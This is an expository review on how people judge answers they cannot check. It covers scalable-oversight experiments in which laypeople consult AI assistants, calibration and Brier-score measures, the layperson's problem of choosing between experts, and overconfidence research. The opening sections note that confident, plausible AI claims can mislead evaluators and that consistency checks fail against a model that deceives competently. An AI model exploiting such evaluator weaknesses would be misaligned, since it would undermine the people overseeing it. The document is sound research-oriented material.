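# How people judge answers they cannot check: feedback, difficulty, time pressure and calibrated confidence

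## What it means to judge an answer one cannot check

People often have to judge how likely an answer is to be correct when they could not have produced it and cannot verify it. For example, a non-lawyer may ask an AI system whether a court would admit a piece of evidence, then have to decide whether to believe the reply. A patient weighing a surgeon's advice faces the same problem. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied for decades how well people's stated confidence matches the facts. AI has made the question more pressing, because developers rely partly on people's judgements of what their systems produce, and the systems can increasingly answer questions that those people cannot. Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose knowledge or abilities exceed their own.

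Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, put 192 people in the non-lawyer's position. Each participant answered four two-choice questions, one each on evidence law, contract law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed on their own. Then, without access to the internet, they questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in a chat window, and typically spent about seven minutes on a question. The experimenters told participants that the assistant was right most of the time but not always, and had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four. Participants' first guesses were right 55% of the time. After the chat, their answers were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying the AI's direct answers.

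The *evaluator* is the person who judges a *proposed solution*, which is an answer, argument, program or proof that someone else puts forward. The *answer key* is the set of correct answers that the experimenter holds or that later events reveal.

An evaluator verifies a proposed answer by working through the problem, for example by applying a rule of evidence to the facts or checking a proof line by line. Someone who cannot do that has to estimate whether the answer is correct, using signs that tend to accompany correct answers. The boundary between verifying and estimating is not sharp. In a later experiment, Recchia's team asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differed in a single word, so a person who speaks no Lojban could mostly check the answer by looking up two dictionary entries, though few legal questions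 can be reduced to such a simple check.

Fluency is the easiest sign to judge an answer by, but it can mislead. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had non-experts answer exam questions with the help of an unreliable AI assistant, and the non-experts sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on an AI's legal advice than on lawyers' advice, although the AI's text scored as harder to read, so ease of reading does not explain everything. The difficult wording may have impressed them, but the experiment cannot confirm this because it did not match the two kinds of text for complexity. Willingness to act on advice is also not quite the same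 as believing it is correct.

The source's record is a better sign on average, but it doesn't show which of the source's answers are right. *Deference* is accepting an answer because the source is usually right, without testing the answer itself. Internal consistency is evidence about the particular answer. Bowman's participants found it useful to ask the assistant about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and to look for contradictions. Recchia and colleagues point out that this check fails if a model is consistently wrong or deceives competently, because its answers won't contradict each other.

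Agreement with others helps to the extent that they reached their views independently. Bowman and colleagues pooled answers to each exam question from four participants who had all consulted the same assistant, weighting the answers by confidence. Pooling raised accuracy from 75% to 78%. Pooled confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

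### One's own answer and someone else's

Most of the classic data on confidence concern people's own answers. In the usual experiment, a participant picks one of two options and then states a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certainty). Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, say this research has focused mainly on general-knowledge questions. The research produced well-known findings such as the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

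People judging someone else's answer lack information they would have about their own, such as whether it came at once or after a long hesitation, though they may know the source's record. Their knowledge also limits the accuracy of their own answers but not the source's. Someone who knows no evidence law will get about half of a set of two-option questions on it right, so they ought to be about 50% confident in their own answers, but about 75% confident in those of an AI that is right three times in four.

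Evaluators also use a different scale. They can give a proposed solution any probability from 0% to 100%, and one who says 30% is rejecting it with 70% confidence. Baranski and Petrusic extended their own scale down to zero because people in pilot tests had sometimes realised just after responding that they had made a mistake. In their first experiment, participants put their confidence below 50% on about a tenth of the trials, which means they judged the answer they had just chosen to be probably wrong. Findings about how people judge their own answers are a reasonable first guess about evaluators, but researchers need to test whether they apply.

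### Calibration, resolution and related measures

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that prove right. If an evaluator states 80% confidence in each of fifty solutions and forty are correct, the evaluator is perfectly calibrated at that level. Calibration is a property of a run of judgements, and a short run is weak evidence of it. A perfectly calibrated evaluator who states 90% confidence in each of ten judgements still has about a 7% chance of getting three or more wrong.

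*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus the proportion correct, when the difference is positive. It is a cruder measure than calibration. Someone who is too confident in the answers they rate at 90% and not confident enough in those they rate at 60% can have an overconfidence of zero and still be badly calibrated.

*Resolution*, sometimes called discrimination, is how well confidence separates correct cases from incorrect ones. The *false positive rate* is the share of incorrect solutions that evaluators accept as correct. It can fall simply because evaluators have become stricter about all solutions, correct and incorrect alike.

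The most common overall measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of judgements, fᵢ is the stated probability that solution i is correct, and oᵢ is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. Judgements that are always certain and right score 0, those that are always certain and wrong score 1, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Brier (1950), at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. His version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and must be halved for comparison with the form above.

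Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. The general name for such a thing is a *proper scoring rule*: a payment or score that is best, on average, for those who state their true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, add that a rule is *strictly* proper if every other statement does worse. The Brier score passes this test. If an evaluator believes a solution is correct with probability p but says q, the expected score is

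p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term vanishes only when q equals p. With a true belief of 70%, honesty costs 0.21 on average and a claim of certainty costs 0.30. Leave out the squaring and the incentive flips. Honesty then costs 0.42 and the claim of certainty 0.30, so exaggeration pays.

In their later experiment, Recchia and colleagues offered some participants a flat bonus for each right answer, counting an answer as right when the participant gave the correct option a probability above 50%. This scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper, because a person who was 60% sure could say 60% or 99% and expect the same money.

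### Splitting the Brier score

A single score mixes several things together. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them. Group the judgements by stated probability, so that group j contains nⱼ judgements at probability fⱼ, of which a share cⱼ turn out correct, and let c be the share correct overall. Then

Brier score = c(1 − c) + (1/n) Σ nⱼ(fⱼ − cⱼ)² − (1/n) Σ nⱼ(cⱼ − c)²

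or, in words, outcome variance plus calibration term minus resolution term. The variance depends only on how many solutions were correct, so the evaluator has no influence over it. The calibration term is a penalty, with 0 as the ideal. The resolution term is a credit and can never exceed the variance, which is at most 0.25. Baranski and Petrusic remark that values above 0.10 are rare in practice for either term.

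Suppose an evaluator judges 100 solutions, assigning a 90% chance of being correct to 40 of them and a 60% chance to the other 60. In the first group, 28 are correct, and in the second, 30 are.

| Stated probability | Solutions | Correct | Calibration term | Resolution term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 (70%) | 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.70)² = 0.0160 | 0.4 × (0.70 − 0.58)² = 0.00576 |
| 60% | 60 | 30 (50%) | 0.6 × (0.60 − 0.50)² = 0.0060 | 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.58)² = 0.00384 |
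| Total | 100 | 58 (58%) | 0.0220 | 0.0096 |

The variance is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.2436, and the Brier score is 0.2436 + 0.0220 − 0.0096 = 0.256. Average confidence is 72% and 58% of the answers are correct, so overconfidence is 14 points.

If the evaluator had said 58% for every solution, the calibration and resolution terms would both have been zero and the score would have been 0.2436, better than the evaluator's actual score. Nobody knows the exact share of correct solutions in advance, but any constant figure from about 47% to 69%, including 50%, would have beaten the evaluator. The evaluator did know something, since the solutions marked 90% were correct more often than the rest, but the exaggerated figures worsened the score more than this knowledge improved it.

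Good calibration alone is therefore a weak recommendation. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to carry information. The forecasts in Brier's own example did carry information. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, where lower is better, against 0.42 for saying 30% every time.

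One fault is also easier to repair than the other. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe calibration and resolution as independent attributes of a forecast. Statistical correction, they explain, can in principle always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. In the example, anyone who has seen the table can read the evaluator's "90%" as 70% and "60%" as 50%. This lowers the score to 0.234, which is better than the constant forecast's score, but it doesn't help identify the 12 wrong solutions among the 40.

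The false positive rate depends on the cutoff the evaluator applies to these numbers. An evaluator who accepts every solution marked above 50% accepts all 42 incorrect ones. Accepting only those marked 90% reduces this to 12 of the 42, a false positive rate of 29%, but also rejects 30 of the 58 correct solutions.

### Three kinds of feedback

*Outcome feedback* means telling evaluators after each judgement whether they were right. Bowman and colleagues gave it by revealing the correct answer after every question. They acknowledged that this feedback would not be available in the situations scalable oversight is meant for, where nobody has the answer.

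*Calibration feedback*, also called performance feedback, is a summary of how often someone was right at each level of confidence. The evaluator in the example would learn that they were right 70% of the time when they said they were 90% confident. This feedback also requires an answer key, and enough judgements at each level for the percentages to be reliable.

*Environmental feedback* is information about the task itself, such as which signs go with correct answers. Recchia and colleagues included some in their tutorial. They explained that the assistant tended not to contradict itself, so an early mistake would shape its later replies, and that clearing the conversation could reveal the mistake. An evaluator can use such advice on a question that has no answer key, as long as someone learned it from questions that had one.

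In theory, calibration feedback should mainly improve the calibration term, while resolution should improve only if evaluators learn to notice something new about the solutions. In practice, how much people learn in either respect varies with the task.

### When the source is usually right

Suppose a source is right 75% of the time. An evaluator who accepts every answer without reading it will also be right 75% of the time, with a false positive rate of 100%. If this evaluator gives each answer a 75% probability of being correct, their calibration is perfect, their resolution is zero and their Brier score is 0.1875, far better than in the worked example.

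So an evaluator adds accuracy only by catching errors, and has to catch more of them than the number of right answers he or she throws out. If the source is right with probability b, and the evaluator rejects a share k of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, the evaluator's accuracy is b(1 − r) + (1 − b)k. This is greater than b only when

k / r > b / (1 − b)

If a source is right 75% of the time, an evaluator must reject its wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate they reject its right ones to be more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If the source is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than 19 times as high, so an evaluator who rejects 5% of the right answers must reject more than 95% of the wrong ones.

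In Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, the AI's direct answer was right in 576 of 768 judgements and wrong in 192. Participants reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also abandoned roughly 100 of the 576 right answers, about 18%. They were thus about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. That ability would have made them more accurate than a source that was right less than about two-thirds of the time, but this AI was right 75% of the time, and they scored four percentage points below it. The 72 corrections also somewhat overstate the participants' own judgement, since in 20 of them the AI had switched to the correct answer and argued for it during the chat.

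One might want more from an evaluator than accuracy. When accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in surgery, an evaluator who catches 37.5% of the errors could be worth having despite the false alarms.

People can also score higher than the source they consult without evaluating its answers. Bowman's participants scored 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, whose best score by itself was 66%. Recchia's team reanalysed those data and found that people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. That may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the assistant when they didn't. This approach works only while people know things the AI does not, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

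*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining human and AI judgments raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which used 3,957 items from safety-relevant tasks, the share was 12.7% for committees of people working without AI help. A perfect rule for choosing between the committee and the AI would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but none of the rules tested brought consistent gains across tasks, and raters who had AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors. On items where the AI's confidence was low, Xu and colleagues raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%, by showing them the AI's two leading answers. Most of that gain came from people adopting correct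 suggestions, and little from overruling wrong ones.

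## A layperson choosing between two experts

A layperson can accept the answers of one reliable expert, but not of two who contradict each other. If one surgeon recommends an operation and another advises against it, the patient cannot settle the matter by working through the medicine and has to decide whom to believe. The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one.

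### Relying on other people's reasons

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that trusting an expert can be rational even for someone who has none of the expert's evidence. If a layperson has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a claim, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too, even if they could not gather, assess or understand the expert's evidence.

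Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, who measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowledge required first-hand evidence, no single author would have known the result.

Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise an objection, but only people with the relevant training can judge whether it is sound, and the layperson may have to drop it while still finding it convincing. He allowed an exception for evidence that the expert is biased or dishonest. He also conceded that when experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, the layperson has no way to choose between them. The rational course is then to suspend belief, but a patient who needs treatment may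 be unable to do that.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) called this case the novice/2-expert problem. Scientists can rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's claims with their own views, but a novice either has no views on the subject or does not trust them enough to use them as a test. Goldman replied to Hardwig that a novice who lacks both experts' reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better. For Goldman, the novice needs only grounds for giving one expert more credence than the other, not for accepting one side outright.

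Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might give a layperson grounds for trusting one expert over another: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Following an argument and judging the arguer

In Goldman's terms, a novice has *direct* justification for believing an expert's conclusion if the novice understands the premises, can check them, and can see that they support the conclusion. This is seldom possible, because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that people outside the field cannot tell whether they are true, and the rival expert will usually dispute how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

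*Indirect* justification comes from how the expert argues. Suppose one expert offers an apparent rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, while the other offers none. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but the best explanation of the pattern may be that the first expert knows more, which would make that expert more likely to be right.

Both steps of this inference are fallible. Goldman gave less weight to quick, smooth replies than to unanswered evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can learn to sound well informed. But unanswered evidence has a similar weakness, because an expert can answer everything by inventing rebuttals, and a novice may be unable to tell these from real ones. Later researchers have had people judge debates to study how often the inference succeeds.

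### When agreement adds evidence

Goldman argued that majority support among other experts is not always a good reason to favor one of the two, because the majority might be a guru and his followers, who believe whatever he believes. Goldman used probability theory to work out when a second opinion adds anything to the first.

Take a yes-or-no question on which the novice starts out undecided, at odds of 1 to 1. An expert who is right five times in six says yes. That is five times as likely to happen if yes is correct as if it is wrong, so the odds become 5 to 1, a confidence of 83%. When a second expert, Y, agrees with the first, X, the novice should multiply the odds again by

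P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is correct) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, and yes is wrong)

If Y is equally accurate and independent, this ratio is also 5, and the odds rise to 25 to 1, or 96%. If Y blindly follows X, Y would have agreed whether X was right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the novice's confidence stays at 83%. The same is true if Y adopts only 40% of X's opinions, provided Y is equally likely to adopt a true one as a false one. Goldman called such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*.

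Barnett worked through further cases in *Belief Dependence*, including the 83% and 96% cases above. The table compares several kinds of second opinion. In every row, X is right five times in six and both experts have said yes.

| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if X is right | Chance of agreeing if X is wrong | Ratio | Novice's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, right five times in six | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5 | 96% |
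| Blind follower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Adopts 40% of X's opinions, true or false | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 83% |
| Copies X, but catches half of X's mistakes | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 91% |
| Right five times in six, but never wrong when X is | 4/5 | 0 | no limit | 100% |

The last row shows an extreme case of two experts with complementary strengths. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between independent experts, because they never make the same mistake.

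People can also be dependent in this sense without having met. Barnett imagines millions of people who determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, a novice should be 90% confident, the same as if only one of them had said so. If one person using a different method, also 90% reliable, then says that the chicken is female, the novice's confidence should fall to 50%. On Barnett's account, the easier it would have been to predict the other opinions from the first, the less they usually add.

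A minority of experts can outweigh a majority whose members are repeating one another. Suppose ten experts say yes, but nine of them are repeating the tenth, while two independent experts say no. If each expert is right five times in six, the evidence favours no by 5 to 1, so there is an 83% chance that the answer is no.

Novices rarely know which experts rely on others for their opinions. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could assume experts were independent until they had evidence otherwise. Goldman thought this was a poor default because people in the same field often share influences. He accepted that a novice might be right to side with the majority when nearly all the experts agree, but thought an uneven split would often not be enough to decide the question.

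In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejected the principle that an opinion adds nothing if it depends entirely on someone else's, and gave a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. In one of his examples, which Alves and Posselt recount in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, people believe whatever a certain weather forecaster predicts. They may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists. If so, their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

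Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right five times in six, or no better than a coin toss. The novice should then be 67% confident in the forecast. If the trust of the forecaster's followers raises the chance that the forecaster is good to 90%, confidence in the forecast should rise to 80%. So followers' opinions can count even when they depend on the forecaster's, as Coady held. But if followers provide evidence only about the forecaster's reliability, no number of them can raise confidence above 83%, the accuracy of a good forecaster, whereas agreement from a second, independent forecaster known to be good could.

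Barnett answers a similar argument by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey by distinguishing between followers checking a source and followers agreeing with it. A novice who already knows that the followers checked a forecaster's record and approved of it learns nothing more on hearing that they, too, expect rain tomorrow.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement. A degree or licence means established members of a field were satisfied that the holder had mastered its methods and accepted its basic claims. Credentials can help a layperson spot an impostor, but they help less when both experts have them. They are also of little use if the field itself is unsound. Goldman cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. Asking other specialists has the same limitation.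 Hardwig noted that a patient who asks several doctors about the local cardiologists still relies on experts, though in a more refined way.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference does not show which analyses were wrong, and the companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knew only that a drug company had sponsored an analysis could have predicted with 95% accuracy that its conclusion would not be unfavourable, so reading the conclusion would have added little information.

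Evidence about the experts' interests helps most when only one of them has something to gain, but often both do. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect, because other experts the novice might consult are likely to share it. Goldman's examples include researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence. He argued that a novice who cannot judge an expert's present claims may still be able to judge past ones, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time can later become checkable by anyone. In 2000, most people could only have guessed whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in the city will be able to find out by looking up. A novice who sees someone repeatedly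 make such predictions correctly can infer that the person has some special knowledge, without knowing what it consists of.

Similarly, a car owner may have no idea what is wrong with an engine but can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Goldman added that many questions have too many possible answers for luck to plausibly explain success, as when a doctor has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines.

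Luck is a more serious worry with yes-or-no predictions. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten in a row right, but if a thousand people guess, there is about a 62% chance that at least one of them will. A layperson who chooses a forecaster for a perfect record therefore needs to know how many others were making predictions.

Records also support some weaker kinds of evidence, including credentials and consensus. If novices can verify that a few people are experts, they have some reason to trust those whom these experts train or recommend. But Goldman acknowledged that novices can only occasionally find out the records of the particular experts they are judging. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate two expert witnesses. Professions with fast feedback, such as weather forecasting, produce the most usable records. Even there, two forecasters with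 equally good records will sometimes disagree, and their records then give no reason to prefer either.

### Where only experts can recognise success

Track records are useful only if outsiders can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if it produces results that an average adult can assess, and *subtle* if it does not. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because outsiders can see that planes rarely crash, and this gives them a reason to trust the profession's licences and peer review. Number theory is plausibly subtle. Nguyen says he cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

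A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Few people can assess particle physics, but anyone can see that nuclear reactors work, and the engineers who build them rely on particle physicists. A subtle field with no such links is a *cognitive island*, where only someone with expertise can identify the experts. Nguyen's main candidates are morality and aesthetics. He adds that isolation comes in degrees, and that high-end finance may have been close to an island before the mortgage crash.

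When outsiders can't check any of a field's answers, other kinds of evidence about its experts are weaker too. A novice can still find out who is paying an expert, or notice which expert leaves objections unanswered. But to learn how reliably these signs indicate error, someone has to compare them with correct answers, and only people who already trust their own expertise could say what those are.

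The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that people who need moral advice cannot identify a good adviser, and that people who can identify one do not need the advice. Nguyen replies that this overlooks everyone in between. Suppose a teacher must decide quickly whether to report a student for plagiarism, and has a friend who takes moments to reach the moral conclusions that take the teacher a month. The teacher has good reason to follow the friend's advice.

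Nguyen argues that people who judge others by their own understanding can still recognise someone as better than themselves, rather than counting every disagreement as the other person's mistake. For example, an academic adviser might keep producing arguments that a student, after reflection, finds better than the student's own. Although the student ends up agreeing, the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, which is evidence that the adviser knows more.

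These replies help people with partial expertise but not Goldman's novice, and Nguyen accepts that a complete novice on an island cannot identify the experts. They also do not offer a way to settle public disputes, because people with different moral views will choose different authorities.

Partial experts whose judgement is badly wrong will choose advisers who share their errors, then grow more confident because those advisers agree with them. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber* and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Trying harder to be fair does not remove the problem, because they would still use the same faulty judgement to choose whom to trust.

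One proposal is to stop selecting advisers and let everyone's opinion count. The philosopher Bert Baumgaertner tested this policy in computer models, which Nguyen discusses. It gave good results only if more confident people were assumed to be more likely to be right. Without that assumption, which Nguyen considers wildly implausible, the policy spread whichever beliefs were most deeply entrenched.

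## Quiz questions: whether harder questions make people overconfident

People who rely on their own judgement to choose an adviser or accept an answer need to know roughly how far to trust that judgement. Psychologists have mostly studied this with quizzes, where researchers can check the answers and control the difficulty. These studies examine how confidence changes when questions are harder than usual, a problem any evaluator may face, although quiz-takers judge their own answers rather than someone else's.

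### The standard experiment

In a typical two-choice quiz, participants decide, for example, whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and state their confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes how the experimenter then groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the share that were right in each group. This plot is called a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated person's results lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident person's lie below it.

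People are usually overconfident. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) cites typical results in which people were right 60% of the time when they were 70% confident, and about 75% of the time when they were 90% confident. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (1993) describes an experiment in which people who said they were 100% sure were right only 70% to 85% of the time.

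In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) studied how this gap depends on difficulty. In one experiment, people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%. In another, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted whether each would rise or fall. They were right 47% of the time, and their average confidence was 65%.

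Another experiment used 150 general-knowledge questions, ranging from ones most people got wrong to ones nearly everyone got right. Overconfidence shrank as accuracy rose, disappeared at about 80% correct and turned into underconfidence on easier questions. This pattern is called the hard-easy effect. Confidence falls on harder questions, but by less than accuracy does.

### Reasons against one's own answer

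Koriat and his co-authors proposed that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. They tested this with questions from the 1977 study, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome.

In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered ten questions in the usual way, then ten more at about three minutes each. For the second set, before choosing, they wrote down every reason they could think of for and against each answer and rated each reason's strength from 1 to 7. Their calibration improved markedly, and most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

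A second experiment, with 200 volunteers, tested which reasons mattered. After choosing an answer, some wrote the best reason for it, some the best reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a supporting reason did not affect calibration, presumably because people already think of one unprompted. Writing a contrary reason improved calibration, though less than the full list had. Writing a supporting reason takes effort too, so effort alone does not explain the improvement. People who wrote one reason of each kind improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their contrary reasons were often qualifications of the supporting ones.

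In Koriat and colleagues' account, people first search their memory until they settle on an answer, favouring reasons for an option over reasons against one. They then review the evidence to decide how confident to be, and tend to disregard whatever contradicts their choice. The ratings from the first experiment fit this account. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason people gave for the answer they chose, and at zero with the strength of the first reason for the answer they rejected.

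That zero is puzzling because it means people who had written down contrary reasons still ignored them when deciding which answers to be surer of. The researchers suggest that having to find objections lowers confidence in general. If so, the exercise helped partly because the questions were fairly hard, with about 64% of answers correct in the 1977 study. Lowering confidence in the same way would make calibration worse on easy questions, where people are already underconfident. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) similarly suggest that the few remedies for overconfidence that have worked may have prompted people to change their numbers without giving them a better sense of what they know.

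### Questions chosen to mislead

Overconfidence may result from the choice of quiz questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned in 1976 that researchers who use only a few questions may accidentally pick too many deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) built a theory of confidence around this problem in *Probabilistic Mental Models*.

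According to the theory, people who do not remember an answer look for a cue that usually goes with it. To decide which of two German cities is larger, for example, someone might ask which has a football team in the top division. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience will choose the city with the team and be about 91% confident, which matches how often that choice is right over all such pairs.

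But quiz-setters don't choose their questions at random. They like surprising facts, so they pick too many questions where a usually reliable cue gives the wrong answer. Gigerenzer's example is whether New York or Rome is farther north. Almost everyone gets this wrong, perhaps because New York has colder winters. A quiz is much less likely to ask about Berlin and Rome, which people would get right. People who take such a quiz will look overconfident even if they know exactly how reliable their cues are in everyday life.

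In one study, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and compared the populations of 300 pairs of cities, formed from a random sample of large West German cities. On the general-knowledge questions, they were right 53% of the time, but their confidence averaged 67%. On the city questions, they were right about 72% of the time, and their overconfidence was close to zero. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 72% of the time on the general-knowledge questions and 91% of the time on the city questions.

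After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. On the general-knowledge quiz they estimated about 25 and had got about 26, although the same students were overconfident about their individual answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that people judge a total by their experience of similar tests and a single answer by its cue. The estimates did not track difficulty, though. The students estimated that they had got about 27 of every 50 city questions right, when they had got about 36. They seem to have assumed that both sets were ordinary quizzes, but only the general-knowledge set was.

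### The reply that random questions can also be hard

The psychologists Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the city questions were also easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the result might just be another case of the hard-easy effect. They asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. People were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, and were overconfident on all three topics, although nobody had picked the questions for being tricky.

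Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) took the same side in *The Hard-Easy Effect in Subjective Probability Calibration* and defended a model that predicts the effect whether or not the questions are selected. In the model, each question gives a person a weak or strong impression that one of the answers is right. The person uses fixed cutoffs to turn the strength of this impression into a confidence level, so a strong impression might always mean 90%. On harder questions, strong impressions are right less often, but the person keeps the same cutoffs and still says 90%.

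To see how large the effect could be, suppose the impressions follow a bell curve and the person's numbers are perfectly calibrated for a test on which they get 80% right. If they use the same numbers on other tests, their average confidence will be about 76% on a harder test, where they get 60% right, and about 89% on an easier one, where they get 95% right. They will be overconfident by 16 points on the hard test and underconfident by 6 on the easy one, because they have not noticed the change in difficulty.

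### Sorting questions by their results

The way a researcher analyses the data can also create a hard-easy effect. Suppose four people answer 256 questions. Each is 75% confident in every answer, and each answer independently has a 75% chance of being right, so all four are perfectly calibrated. The researcher then sorts the questions by how many of the four people got them right. The table shows the expected results.

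| People who got the question right | Questions | Share of answers correct | Average confidence | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 81 | 100% | 75% | 25 points underconfident |
| Three | 108 | 75% | 75% | None |
| Two or fewer | 67 | 45% | 75% | 30 points overconfident |

None of these questions was harder than any other. People were unlucky on the 67 that look hard, and no one could have known in advance to lower their confidence. The researcher uses the share correct twice, first to decide which questions are hard and then to calculate overconfidence, which is confidence minus the share correct. Bad luck on a question therefore makes it look harder and makes people look more overconfident about it. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, call this problem *linear dependency*. It also occurs when researchers compare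 people or whole tests instead of questions.

A researcher can avoid the problem by measuring difficulty and overconfidence on separate data. Lichtenstein and her co-authors compared hard and easy parts of one test, and also compared whole tests that were hard or easy. *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst, 2020) reprints their chart, in which the curves for easy material lie above those for hard material in both comparisons. Luck on individual answers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though luck can also affect the score on a whole test.

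### The ends of the scale

The confidence scale causes a further problem because it runs only from 50% to 100%. If people are guessing, and so right half the time, their average confidence can only match or exceed their accuracy, while if they get everything right, it can only match or fall below it.

The limits of the confidence scale, 50% and 100%, matter because people do not always report exactly the confidence they feel. Someone who feels 100% sure may say 95% but cannot say 105% the next time to make up for it, and someone who is guessing may say 55% but never 45%. These errors raise average confidence on very hard tests and lower it on very easy ones. Juslin and colleagues estimated that imprecision of the size they saw in their own data would by itself produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test with 50% of answers correct and 6 points of underconfidence on one with 100% correct.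 Overconfidence would change to underconfidence at about 75% correct, close to where researchers find the change.

### How much of the effect remains

Juslin's team collected results from 95 samples of selected questions and 35 samples of questions that researchers had drawn at random from a defined class, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. People were right 64% of the time on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so they were overconfident by 9 points on the selected questions and 1 point on the random ones. Difficulty did not account for the whole difference. When the team compared hard samples with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

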